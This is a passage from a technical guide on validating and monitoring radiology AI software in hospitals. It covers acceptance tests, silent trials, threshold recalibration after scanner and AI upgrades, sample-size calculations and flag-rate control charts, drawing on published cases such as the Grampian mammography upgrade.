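Next, the hospital runs the software on archived examinations with a known diagnosis. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises this even for products with a CE mark, the European sign of conformity. The images should reflect local protocols and patients, and the developer must not have used them. The American College of Radiology adds that the images should come from various scanner makers, models and protocols, and should include both good and poor image quality. If the hospital uses very low-dose or AI-processed images, the test should include those too.

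Hospitals differ in how many examinations they use to test the software. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a radiologist at a Swedish hospital recalls a test on somewhere between a hundred and a thousand cases before the software went live.

The result also depends on which examinations staff leave out. Blum and colleagues began with 28,016 Swiss mammograms but had to exclude 4,256 from a site whose device was incompatible with the software until September 2023, and another 485 that the software could not process. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of accuracy, but in an acceptance test the hospital should report such examinations as failures to produce a result, because in clinical use those women would have no AI reading.

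Staff should send the archived images through the same router and server as live ones. If they give the vendor the images on a disc instead, they test only the model and not its installation in the hospital network.

### Silent trial

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software runs on live examinations but clinicians cannot see its results. The trial can expose installation faults that a test on stored images missed.

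*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from its training, but 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial between August and December 2020. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney in the trial.

The team first suspected that the low AUC was due to differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training set and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and whether the image showed the left or right kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the training images were JPEG files, whereas the new ones were PNG files. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85. After they retrained the model with the new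 data added, it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

People could see that something was wrong without waiting for the infants' operations, because a model that flags every patient is obviously faulty within a day. Finding the cause took longer, and the plausible clinical explanation was mostly wrong.

A silent trial can also help a hospital choose the software's settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team used its trial results to configure the software and prepare the safety documents for deployment.

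A silent trial measures missed disease poorly because the diagnoses come from the usual readers. If the software flags a cancer that they overlooked, nobody recalls the patient, and the flag counts as a false alarm until the cancer appears. The hospital should decide beforehand whether a radiologist will review high-scoring examinations that the readers cleared. With this review, the trial is no longer fully silent because the software's output can affect care, but a patient could benefit.

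### A threshold set on 2016 images

Google and the NHS tested the same mammography software on old images and then in a silent trial, so their results show how well performance on old images predicts performance in the trial. They first ran the software on examinations, nearly all from 2015 and 2016, of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*).

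The software detected 54.1% of cancers, while the first human reader detected 43.7%. Both figures look low because the count includes cancers that appeared between screening rounds or at the next round, three years later. Among cancers that screening had found at the time, the software flagged 91.3%. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the first reader. Its performance did not drop at any of the five services and was similar on Hologic, Siemens and GE devices.

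The software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on Hologic's newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on its older Lorad Selenia. Reporting results only by manufacturer would have hidden this problem, because the newer model accounted for 4,692 examinations and the older one for 77,840, giving a combined rate of 6.6%.

The silent trial covered 12 screening sites of two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. Kelly and colleagues set an initial threshold for each service from the 2016 data. Their target was for the software to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader did. After about two weeks, they checked the rates and raised the thresholds.

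| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial threshold** | | |
| Examinations | 1,358 | 2,320 |
| AI recall rate | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Difference | 7.5 points | 7.0 points |
| **Adjusted threshold** | | |
| Examinations | 1,862 | 3,726 |
| AI recall rate | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader's recall rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Difference | 2.0 points | 5.3 points |

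Service 1 just met the target after the adjustment, but service 2 still missed it by a wide margin. In the retrospective test, the software had recalled 6.5% of women and the first reader 5.5%.

The software recognised cancer as well as before, with a per-breast AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images. But its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, as they did between devices in Switzerland. Kelly and colleagues blame several changes over the eight years: the newer Hologic model had come into use, human readers had become more specific, especially at service 2, and the mix of patients differed. They do not say how much each contributed.

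The two services had supplied 45,653 examinations to the retrospective analysis, but the initial thresholds were still far off, and the first 3,678 current examinations were enough to show this. More data from 2016 would not have helped. A hospital should therefore take its test images from the past few months where it can, report results for each scanner model, and treat a threshold from archived images as provisional until a silent trial confirms it.

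Kelly and colleagues did not yet know who had cancer, so they raised the threshold until the software's recall rate matched the human one. They could not tell how many more cancers the higher threshold would miss. The trial included only 73 cancers found at screening. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, so a hospital that adjusts the threshold after one unusual week may make the setting worse.

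### Limited and full release

A silent trial cannot show what clinicians do with the results. Partly for this reason, *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, places a limited trial between offline tests and full deployment. Departments use this trial to collect staff feedback and workflow data.

At Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues begin the limited release by checking that the routing rules pick up every series the algorithm needs and that processing is fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then use the algorithm in their ordinary work. If it proves safe and useful, the team gives everyone access, usually at one site first, and refines the routing rules as more sites join. Volunteers are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, so they may tolerate faults that others will not.

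Limited release also tests whether staff can handle the work that the software creates. NHS screening uses two readers, and at some services a further panel decides when they disagree, a process called arbitration. Kelly and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had replaced the second reader. Ordinary reads would have fallen by 46.4%, while arbitration reads would have risen by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time would still have fallen by 32%, even though an arbitration read takes about 132 seconds and an ordinary one 25. But some services let radiographers do ordinary reads and not arbitration, so part of the time saved there would be radiographers' time, while the extra arbitration would fall to other staff. The study's targets for the silent trial therefore included a limit on arbitration of 2.5 times the usual rate.

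Existing software and paper workflows are also obstacles. The NHS screening software could not automatically accept AI results, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not give. Eight of the nine services the team interviewed still used paper to show which reading step came next.

Full release should proceed site by site. A second hospital in the same group has a different router or scanner, so results from the first do not show whether the second hospital's connections work or its flag rate is right. Before the software goes live anywhere, the hospital also has to name someone who can switch it off.

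### How many examinations a test needs

The usual formula for the number of cases needed to estimate a percentage is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected share, d is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 85% with a margin of 10 percentage points,

n = 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.10² ≈ 49 cancers.

In the Swiss programme, screening found 5.73 cancers per 1,000 women on the Philips device. At that rate, finding 49 cancers would require screening about 8,550 women on each device. The flag rate is much easier to estimate, because every examination counts towards it, whether or not the diagnosis is known.

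| Quantity | Expected value | Margin | Cancers needed | Examinations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 10 points | 49 | 8,550 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 5 points | 196 | 34,200 |
| Flag rate | 12.7% | 4 points | – | 267 |
| Flag rate | 12.7% | 2 points | – | 1,065 |

The programme took 5,764 mammograms on Philips devices in two years. At that rate, it would have needed three years to estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, but less than five months to estimate the flag rate to within 2 percentage points. Hospitals that test locally can therefore detect a shift in the software's scores much sooner than they can detect missed disease.

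The Swiss results support this. In a sample of 100 Philips examinations at the common threshold, a hospital would typically have seen 5 flags, compared with the programme's average of about 19. If the device flagged examinations at the average rate, fewer than one in 10,000 such samples would have so few flags. By contrast, even after two years and 35 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the Philips device ran from 47.8% to 80.9%. Staff who find an unexpected flag rate still have to check whether a difference in patients explains it.

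Kelly and colleagues estimate that a margin of 5 points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, which agrees with the table. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which seems too few. Screening at their five services found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, so finding 150 to 200 would take roughly 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

With an archive, staff can reduce the computing by running only images of 49 known cancers and a sample of healthy women. They still have to wait until the device has imaged 49 women with cancer, and a new device has no such archive. Common conditions are far easier to test. If one X-ray in five at an emergency department shows a fracture, collecting 49 fractures takes about 245 X-rays.

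The pass criterion has to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital requires the software to find at least 42 of 49 cancers, or 86%. Software with a true sensitivity of 85% would fail almost half the time. If the hospital instead fails the software only when it misses 13 or more cancers, the same software would fail about 3% of the time, and software with a true sensitivity of 65% about 92% of the time. Software at 75% would still pass slightly more often than not, so a test with 49 cancers can reliably detect only a serious loss of sensitivity.

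### Choosing which configurations to test

A hospital group with 864 possible configurations cannot run thousands of examinations on each. It can instead test the configurations it uses most, those that carry the most risk, or a set that includes every pair of settings at least once.

Choosing by volume starts with the combinations that appear most often in the headers. This protects the most patients per test and makes it easiest to collect enough examinations. It neglects rare combinations, such as those involving an old scanner at an outlying clinic, where the images may be the least like the vendor's.

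When staff choose tests by risk, they start with the differences most likely to alter the images and the errors most likely to harm someone. A new reconstruction method ranks above a new archive, and software that lets normal examinations go unread ranks above software that only reorders a list. The ranking relies on judgement, so staff may overlook a difference that matters, as the Toronto team initially did with the file format.

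Pairwise testing needs less judgement. The tester chooses a set of configurations in which every value of each setting occurs at least once with every value of every other setting. With two scanners, two reconstruction filters and two archives, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Scanner | Filter | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Smooth | Old |
| 2 | A | Sharp | New |
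| 3 | B | Smooth | New |
| 4 | B | Sharp | Old |

The method works because one or two conditions are enough to trigger most software faults. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Neither condition caused the failure alone. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises studies in which one or two conditions triggered most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more.

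In the 864-configuration example, pairwise coverage needs at least 24 tests, because the 6 scanner models and 4 reconstruction settings alone form 24 pairs. Those 24 tests can cover all 161 pairs of values among the six settings, but they can miss a fault that occurs only with a particular combination of three settings. In the small table, for example, no test combines scanner A with both the smooth filter and the new archive. The larger example has 72 combinations of scanner model, reconstruction setting and AI version, and 24 tests cover at most a third of them.

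NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that failures in medical device software involved between one and four interacting variables. The Philips viewer's fault with Siemens blood-flow studies required three. Testing every three-way combination in the example would take at least 72 tests, which may still be feasible if each test is a single examination.

NIST's evidence concerns faults that either occur or do not. A trained model can also become gradually less accurate, which one examination per combination will not show. Pairwise coverage therefore suits the connection test, where 24 examinations can expose a lost result or a wrong series. Testing accuracy with even 200 examinations per combination would take 4,800 examinations, few of which would show disease, so a hospital does better to concentrate accuracy testing on the busiest configurations and the few that look most risky.

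### Hospitals too small to test alone

A hospital that performs 3,000 screening mammograms a year would need almost three years to collect 8,550. It may also have no data scientist and only a part-time physicist. An obvious objection to requiring acceptance testing is that such hospitals cannot do it, so their patients would go without useful software.

Hospitals can pool their tests, but only if their configurations match in everything that affects the images. Six hospitals of that size with the same device, settings and AI version would have 8,550 examinations in under six months. Each hospital still has to run its own connection test because each has its own router. The American College of Radiology allows a regional collaboration, a larger organisation or the vendor to fill some of the roles in its standard, and one person may fill several. It also runs a recognition scheme for imaging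 AI whose members form a learning community.

Vendors can do some of the work. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion to the Google and NHS study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to choose a local threshold, and said it would do the same before clinical use at any NHS centre. This is a serious offer, but the vendor has an interest in the system passing, so the hospital should choose the recent examinations and write the criteria itself. It also needs the vendor's agreement on what it may change. In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) consider local testing a normal duty. They say that the right to adjust a threshold depends on the product and local governance, and that retraining almost always requires the vendor and a regulatory review.

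The cheapest test is to run a shared set of images with confirmed diagnoses through the hospital's own installation and compare the results with those from other hospitals. This would expose a wrong software version or a file-format error like the one in Toronto. It cannot show how the software performs on the hospital's own scanner, because the images came from other machines. In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, Barati, Duan and colleagues advise institutions to keep their own benchmark set as well, which they can reuse after upgrades.

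Awais and Rehman also propose that departments without data scientists at least assemble a representative local test set, define what the software is for, compare its output with radiologists' readings or another accepted standard, and check the results for each major scanner and protocol. They do not say how large the set should be. For mammography, 267 recent examinations per device would be enough to estimate the flag rate to within about 4 percentage points, and the hospital with 3,000 mammograms a year collects that many in five weeks if it has one device. The hospital can get evidence on sensitivity from a pooled test or from the vendor's results for the same device. If neither exists, it cannot estimate how many cancers the software will miss and should not use the software clinically on that device's images.

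## Managing upgrades to scanners, networks and AI software

An acceptance test applies to a system as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards, the manufacturer's engineer installs new software on a scanner, a radiographer edits a protocol, the archive manager moves the PACS to new servers, a contractor rewrites a routing rule, and the AI vendor releases a new version. Any of these changes can turn an evaluated configuration into an untested one, and the people who make them work for different organisations and often don't tell one another. A hospital can guard against this with change control, the rule that nobody alters part of a system until someone has assessed the effect on the other parts.

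Upgrades are frequent. Mackenzie and colleagues followed 26 Hologic mammography machines, all tested by one medical physics department, from 2011 to 2024. At any one time, the machines ran between two and six software versions. One version stayed in use for ten years, while others were replaced after a year or two. AI software can change faster. According to an assessment for NICE, the body that advises the NHS on new technologies, the vendor of one lung-nodule tool usually planned two updates a year. A hospital with ten AI tools on that schedule would have 20 AI updates a year, in addition to any scanner upgrades.

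### A mammography upgrade in Scotland

The best-documented case comes from NHS breast screening in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. In a retrospective study that did not affect anyone's care, researchers ran version 2.0.1 of Kheiron's product Mia on the stored mammograms of 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines, a model on which nobody had evaluated Mia before.

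At the vendor's preset threshold, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it separated cancers from healthy breasts well, but the threshold was wrong for these machines. The vendor calculated a new threshold from a sample of local examinations.

The new threshold also revealed that the monthly flag rate had jumped on four of the machines and stayed high. The jumps came on different dates, and the researchers found from the image headers that each one coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly flag rates were 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and 23.8% to 38.6% with the new. Mia had not changed. A change in the women invited for screening would probably have affected all the machines at once, so the different dates strongly suggest that the upgrades caused the jumps.

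The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it, and specificity was 95.1% and 95.6%, so the people reading the mammograms had no reason to suspect a problem. The average flag rate over the three years would not have helped much either. The rate was roughly 11% before the upgrade and 30% after it, but only 18% of the examinations came after the upgrade, so the average would be about 14.5%, which looks like the rate of a slightly oversensitive tool.

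The vendor then set one threshold for each version of the mammography software, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. On examinations not used to set the thresholds, Mia would have recalled 277 of 303 screen-detected cancers (91.4%), compared with the first reader's 261, and 47 of 138 cancers that appeared between screening rounds. But it would still have recalled 13.0% of women, compared with the first reader's 5.4%, so recalibration did not make it suitable to work alone.

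Later accounts of this study differ from it. In its 2026 guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists writes that a site had "implemented" the tool and that the clinical team saw its recall rate triple to nearly 50% after the upgrade, which reads like a live incident. The College's earlier consultation draft, *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, did describe the evaluation as retrospective. Both versions also merge two findings. The nearly 50% rate came from the preset threshold over the whole three years, and the tripling appeared only at the later, local threshold.

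The fourfold increase that Mackenzie and colleagues cite comes from the same study, but they identify the upgrade as version 1.10.0.412, not 1.8. The difference matters because the notes for 1.10.0.412 list a higher X-ray dose for breasts up to 50 mm thick and an optional change to how the machine displays the edge of the breast, either of which could plausibly alter scores. While the version remains in doubt, a hospital has to check its flag rates to tell whether it is affected, because it cannot rely on its version number.

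The same upgrade can also help one model and harm another. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested models that classify breast lumps from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. With data from the updated ultrasound software, the AUC rose for two models (from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934) and fell for a third (from 0.894 to 0.847). If one AI vendor has cleared a scanner upgrade, the hospital still has to check with every other vendor whose product uses that scanner's images.

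### New versions of the AI software

A new version of an AI product can perform better on average but worse for some patients. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations, all from one model of Siemens machine. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. The AUC for screen-detected cancers rose from 0.949 with version 1.7 to 0.976 with version 2.1.

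| | Top score, version 1.7 | Top score, version 2.1 | Gained the top score | Lost the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 screen-detected cancers | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) | 58 | 11 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) | 23 | 24 |

Of the 200 interval cancers, which appeared after a negative screening result, 47 moved into or out of the top group, though the totals do not show this movement. Of the 11 screen-detected cancers that lost the top score, both radiologists had rated three as at least moderately suspicious.

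These shifts matter most where the score determines how many radiologists read the images. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that used version 1.7, two radiologists read the examinations with the top score and one read the rest. If a programme with that rule had switched to version 2.1, the 58 cancers would have gained a second reader and the 11 would have lost one. The number of examinations needing two readers would have risen by about 5%.

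An update can also shift scores overall, as the mammography upgrade did in Scotland. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions of a product that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. They used stored X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, of whom 280 had tested positive. The median score rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one.

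| | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, old threshold | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, new threshold | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A programme that installed the new version but kept its old threshold would have tested 570 more people to find 17 more cases. That is about 34 tests for each extra case, compared with about six tests per case with the old version. Recalibration removed the extra testing, but the new version was then no better than the old one at the sensitivity the programme wanted, despite its slightly higher AUC. Most people in the sample had X-rays that a radiologist had already judged abnormal, so specificity would probably be higher in ordinary screening.

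Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give users little guidance on how new versions differ. *Is a score enough?* points out that radiologists may not know about an update and may go on reading a score of 3 as before.

Software updates can also change measurements. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a tool that measures lung nodules on CT. In an internal audit, the old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in size could have altered follow-up. The college gives no sample size or source for these figures and does not say which version was more accurate. Its charts are labelled as comparing a "secondary scan" with a "primary scan", so the two versions may not have analysed the same images. The example illustrates a real risk, but its percentages are not a reliable estimate of how often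 updates cause problems.

Some updates make little difference. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, a trade-press account of a British study, describes a test of two versions of Lunit's mammography product on 600 cases that the NHS uses to check its human readers. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new, a difference that could be due to chance. Testing on a national set like this can be quick because the diagnoses are already known. But the set has a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, so the results cannot predict the flag rate at a particular hospital.

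### An archive upgrade that went wrong

Upgrading an image archive can make images unavailable without changing them. *A case report of system configuration issue in medical imaging* (Jabin, Wepa and Hassoun, 2024) analyses an anonymous report from Swedish healthcare. A hospital had changed the hardware, server operating system and database software behind its PACS. For several weeks the system was slow and staff could not open some examinations. The supplier eventually found that one setting was missing. Without it, the PACS spent much of its time updating image files unnecessarily, and it locked the examinations during these updates.

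The archive also had two halves that were supposed to hold the same images. At 11:55 one morning, staff made a planned switch from one half to the other, but some of the newest examinations had not been copied. Images for two emergency patients were unavailable before surgery. Copying continued until about midnight. One of the supplier's tools had shown the halves as 100% synchronised, but it had rounded the figure. In an archive of a million examinations, a display that rounds to the nearest whole percent can show 100% when 5,000 are missing.

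The incident did not involve AI, and one report cannot show how often this happens. But AI software that fetched images from this archive would have found none to analyse for the newest patients. After an archive upgrade, staff should compare the number of examinations on each side, not a percentage, and repeat the connection test with new scans.

### Notice and impact assessment

The hospital's contracts should require every supplier, including the AI vendor, the scanner manufacturer, the PACS company and any outside contractor, to announce changes in writing, well in advance, with the new version number. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says that each AI update should arrive with new technical documentation and validation reports. Mackenzie and colleagues found that release notes don't always list every change, so the hospital should also ask the supplier directly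 whether the upgrade can alter any pixel value or header field.

People will sometimes fail to give notice of a change, particularly to colleagues in the same hospital. As a backstop, the AI server can record each scanner's software version and alert staff whenever an image header from that scanner shows a different one. In Grampian, this would have alerted staff at the first image after each machine's upgrade.

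Next, someone uses the inventory to work out which AI tools depend on the changed part, and decides what to test.

| Change | Who usually makes it | What it can alter | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software version | AI vendor | Scores, measurements, outlines | Rerun stored examinations, then run both versions in parallel |
| Operating system or software library on the AI server | Hospital IT or AI vendor | Image preparation, speed | Rerun stored examinations |
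| Router or archive | Archive manager or contractor | Which images arrive, whether results return | Repeat the connection test |
| Scanner software, dose or protocol | Manufacturer's engineer, physicist, radiographer | Pixels and header | New scans, phantoms or reprocessed raw data |

The assessment should also cover whether the AI tool stays on while staff evaluate the change. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends an impact assessment for any change to scanners, workflow or software and, where the change warrants it, revalidation before staff reactivate the tool. Keeping the tool off until it is revalidated is a sensible default for changes that can alter pixels, but doing so for every security patch would leave tools switched off for much of the year.

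### Rerunning stored examinations

The hospital keeps a fixed set of examinations for testing AI updates. Staff run the set through the old and new versions and compare the results case by case. Both versions process the same images, so differences between patients cannot explain a change in the results. Staff can therefore detect a shift in scores with far fewer examinations than they would need if they compared one month's patients with the next.

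After an upgrade to software that outlines organs for radiotherapy planning, Barati and colleagues reran 75 stored CT scans from the original acceptance test at a Texas cancer centre. On average, the new version was as good as the old one or slightly better for the head and neck, chest and male pelvis. But in one patient it drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. A treatment plan based on that outline could misjudge the dose to the spinal cord, and an average over all patients would hardly have shown the error. Barati and colleagues recommend reporting such failures separately.

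A small set will miss most rare failures. If the new version fails on a share p of examinations, the chance that a set of n contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the software fails on 1% of examinations, a test set of 18 examinations has a 17% chance of including at least one failure, and a set of 200 has an 87% chance. The set should include images from every scanner model in use, some examinations that show known disease and a few that the software should refuse. Staff should keep the set from the vendor, who might tune the software to it, and replace images from scanners that the hospital no longer owns.

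After the rerun, the hospital can give the new version its own silent trial while clinicians still see the old version's results. Codlin and colleagues think tuberculosis programmes are unlikely to run two versions in parallel. A hospital that does so may have to pay for a second licence and more computing. Even a short trial gives useful evidence about the flag rate, and the hospital can negotiate one in the original contract.

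### Testing a scanner upgrade

Rerunning stored images cannot test a scanner upgrade. Let r be the raw data from the detector, P the scanner's processing and A the AI software. The archive holds the processed images, P_old(r). For an AI update, the hospital compares

A_old(P_old(r)) with A_new(P_old(r)),

and it has everything it needs. For a scanner upgrade, the comparison is

A(P_old(r)) with A(P_new(r)),

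and the archive does not contain P_new(r). If researchers in Grampian had rerun a set of images from before the upgrade, Mia should have returned the same scores as before, because neither the images nor the AI had changed.

The most direct way to test an upgrade is on new patients. The hospital hides the AI results from the upgraded machine and counts the flags. Suppose the old flag rate was 11% and staff decide to stop if the software flags 11 or more of the first 50 women. If the rate has risen to 30%, they will stop 92% of the time, and if it hasn't changed, they will stop by mistake about 2% of the time. A machine in Grampian imaged about 310 women a month, so reaching 50 would take less than a week. Detecting smaller shifts takes more examinations, and counting flags is almost no help in detecting missed cancers. A hospital with several machines should upgrade one first and compare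 it with the others over the same weeks.

Phantoms are good at showing that an upgrade has altered the images, and they can do so before any patient is scanned. Mackenzie and colleagues show images of the same breast phantom on the same Fujifilm machine before and after an update. The exposure settings were similar, but the later image had visibly higher contrast. Both images have to be of the same physical phantom, because phantoms of one design vary. Phantoms are poor at predicting how patients' AI scores will change, because processing may treat plastic differently from tissue and AI scores for a phantom vary from one exposure to the next.

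The third option is to reprocess raw data. If the CT scanner still has the raw data from last week's patients, the manufacturer's engineer can use the new software to reconstruct images from it, which supplies the missing P_new(r) for the same patients. Staff have to arrange this before the upgrade because scanners often keep raw data only briefly. Mammography services rarely store unprocessed images. Reprocessing cannot show the effect of a new dose or detector, because the raw data were collected with the old one.

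### Recalibration and rollback

If scores have shifted but the software still separates disease from health, the hospital or vendor can set a new threshold. But few patients with confirmed disease will have been scanned since the upgrade. In Grampian, the vendor needed 35 additional cancer cases to set a stable threshold for the new mammography software. Matching the old flag rate is quicker than waiting for confirmed cases, though it will not show whether the software has become worse at recognising cancer. It is easier to defend after an upgrade than between two hospitals, because the same machine usually serves much the same patients as before.

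While some scanners run the new software and others the old, each version needs its own threshold. The AI system has to read the software version from each image's header and apply the matching threshold. The hospital should ask whether the product can do this before buying it.

*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* describes releasing an upgrade in stages, with closer monitoring after the first stage and triggers the hospital sets beforehand for rolling back to the previous version. A trigger might be a doubling of the flag rate or a single result filed under the wrong patient. Someone on duty needs the authority to roll back without calling a meeting.

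A hospital can reverse an AI update if the vendor keeps the old version available. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that some scanner upgrades cannot be reversed. The hospital then has to recalibrate the AI software or stop using it on that scanner's images. Whether or not the change can be reversed, staff also have to find the patients whose results came from the faulty configuration, so the system must record the scanner software, AI version and threshold for every examination.

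### Delaying updates

Refusing upgrades is the surest way to keep a tested configuration, and some delay is reasonable. But an old AI version may miss cancers that the new one would flag, and old software keeps its known security flaws. An AI server connects to the archive and sometimes to the vendor's computers outside the hospital, so an intruder could do damage well beyond the AI tool.

Installing every update immediately is not safe either. Jabin (2024), in *Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue*, describes an unplanned security patch that disrupted patient monitoring and daily clinical work. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* covers a much larger failure in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike took down computers in many hospitals. It notes that automated updates can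 disrupt care even though they are critical to security.

A hospital can install security patches sooner than new AI models. A security patch to the operating system rarely changes how a model scores an image, so staff can rerun a short benchmark set, repeat the connection test and install the patch within days. They can hold back a new AI model until they have completed the full comparison, even if a regulator has authorised the update in advance. This works only if the vendor supplies security fixes separately from model updates and supports the older version for long enough, so the contract should require both and ban automatic updates to the model.

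Some vendors will deliver a security fix only as part of a new AI version. The hospital can then restrict the server's network connections while it tests the new version, with a fixed deadline for finishing. If the flaw is too serious to wait, the hospital must either run an untested model or switch the tool off. If the software only reorders a list that radiologists read anyway, switching it off for two weeks means that some patients wait longer for their scans to be read. If the software has replaced one of two readers, the department must first find someone to do that reading.

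## Monitoring the system in use and responding to failures

Change control works for changes that someone announces or that the AI server can read from a header. The hospital discovers other changes, such as a new referral clinic that alters the mix of patients, only by monitoring the system in use. It can't assume that the vendor is doing this monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

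In a 2024 lecture reported in Keen's *The “watchdogs” of AI radiology tools*, the radiologist Raym Geis said that AI tools "fail silently, slowly, and subtly". The best-documented failures, such as the jump in flag rates in Grampian and the stoppage of Mayo Clinic's nerve-fibre tool, were silent but not slow. Slow failures are harder to notice, so they may be underrepresented in the published cases.

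A hospital can watch five signals, and each of them misses something.

| Signal | Delay | Cost | Failures it shows | Failures it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations sent and results returned | Hours to a day | Very low | Broken routing rules, server faults, lost results | Wrong results that arrive on time |
| Input statistics | Days | Low for headers, higher for pixels | New scanners, protocols and software; altered images | Faults in the AI software or on the way back |
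| Flag rate | One to several weeks | Low | Shifted scores, wrong thresholds | Missed disease offset by extra false alarms |
| Agreement with radiologists' reports | Days to weeks | Moderate | Wrong results, whatever the cause | Mistakes that the radiologist shares |
| Confirmed outcomes | Months to years | High | Disease that software and radiologist both missed | Anything recent |

### Counting examinations and results

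The simplest check is to compare the number of eligible examinations in the PACS with the number of results returned. Mayo Clinic, one of the few hospitals to publish its monitoring results, sends staff a weekly email with the number of runs for each tool. Cook and colleagues report that this email and their control charts revealed two tools whose counts had dropped to zero. One was the nerve-fibre tool. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped receiving images after a change to the technical architecture. The team retired it because another model was already available for the same job.

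A total run count for all 17 tools would have hidden both failures. The nerve-fibre tool averages 29 runs a week out of about 10,400, so losing it lowers the total by 0.3%. Averages over time can also hide failures. When Mayo's artery tool began to fail on images from the new CT scanners, its monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024 while the running average stayed below 5%.

An unusually high count can also be a sign of a problem. Mayo's radiologists accept or reject some results in a special viewer, and accepted results can enter the patient's record. One week, the number of these actions for a body-composition tool was far above normal. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney-stone tool had been clicking on the wrong entries. The team then improved its training material.

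### Watching the inputs

Input statistics can reveal a change before it affects any result, and they often point to the cause. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from outside imaging, a model that the health organisation Clalit uses to predict which patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in one of the model's inputs, a blood test, caused by a new laboratory kit introduced that March. The test carried too little weight in the model for the shift to matter much. After an input alarm, staff therefore still have to find out whether the change affects patients.

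The hospital can monitor an image's header fields, its pixels or both. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a monitoring platform on stored chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. Its authors include staff of Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform. A neural network converted each X-ray into a list of numbers, and the platform measured how far each list was from the average. At one trust, the platform marked 78 of 898 X-rays as outliers. Most of these had a visible explanation, such as a badly positioned patient or an implant.

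However, the team set the limit slightly above the 90th percentile of the same X-rays, so the platform would have marked nearly a tenth of them as outliers regardless of their quality. In live use, the limit has to be based on images from an earlier period, so that a rise in the share of outliers shows that the images have changed.

### A control chart for the flag rate

A control chart plots a figure week by week against limits that it would rarely cross by chance. Suppose a hospital sends 500 examinations a week to its AI software from ten equally busy scanners, and the software normally flags 12% of them. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above this baseline:

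limit = p + 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n] = 0.12 + 3 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) = 0.164, or 16.4%.

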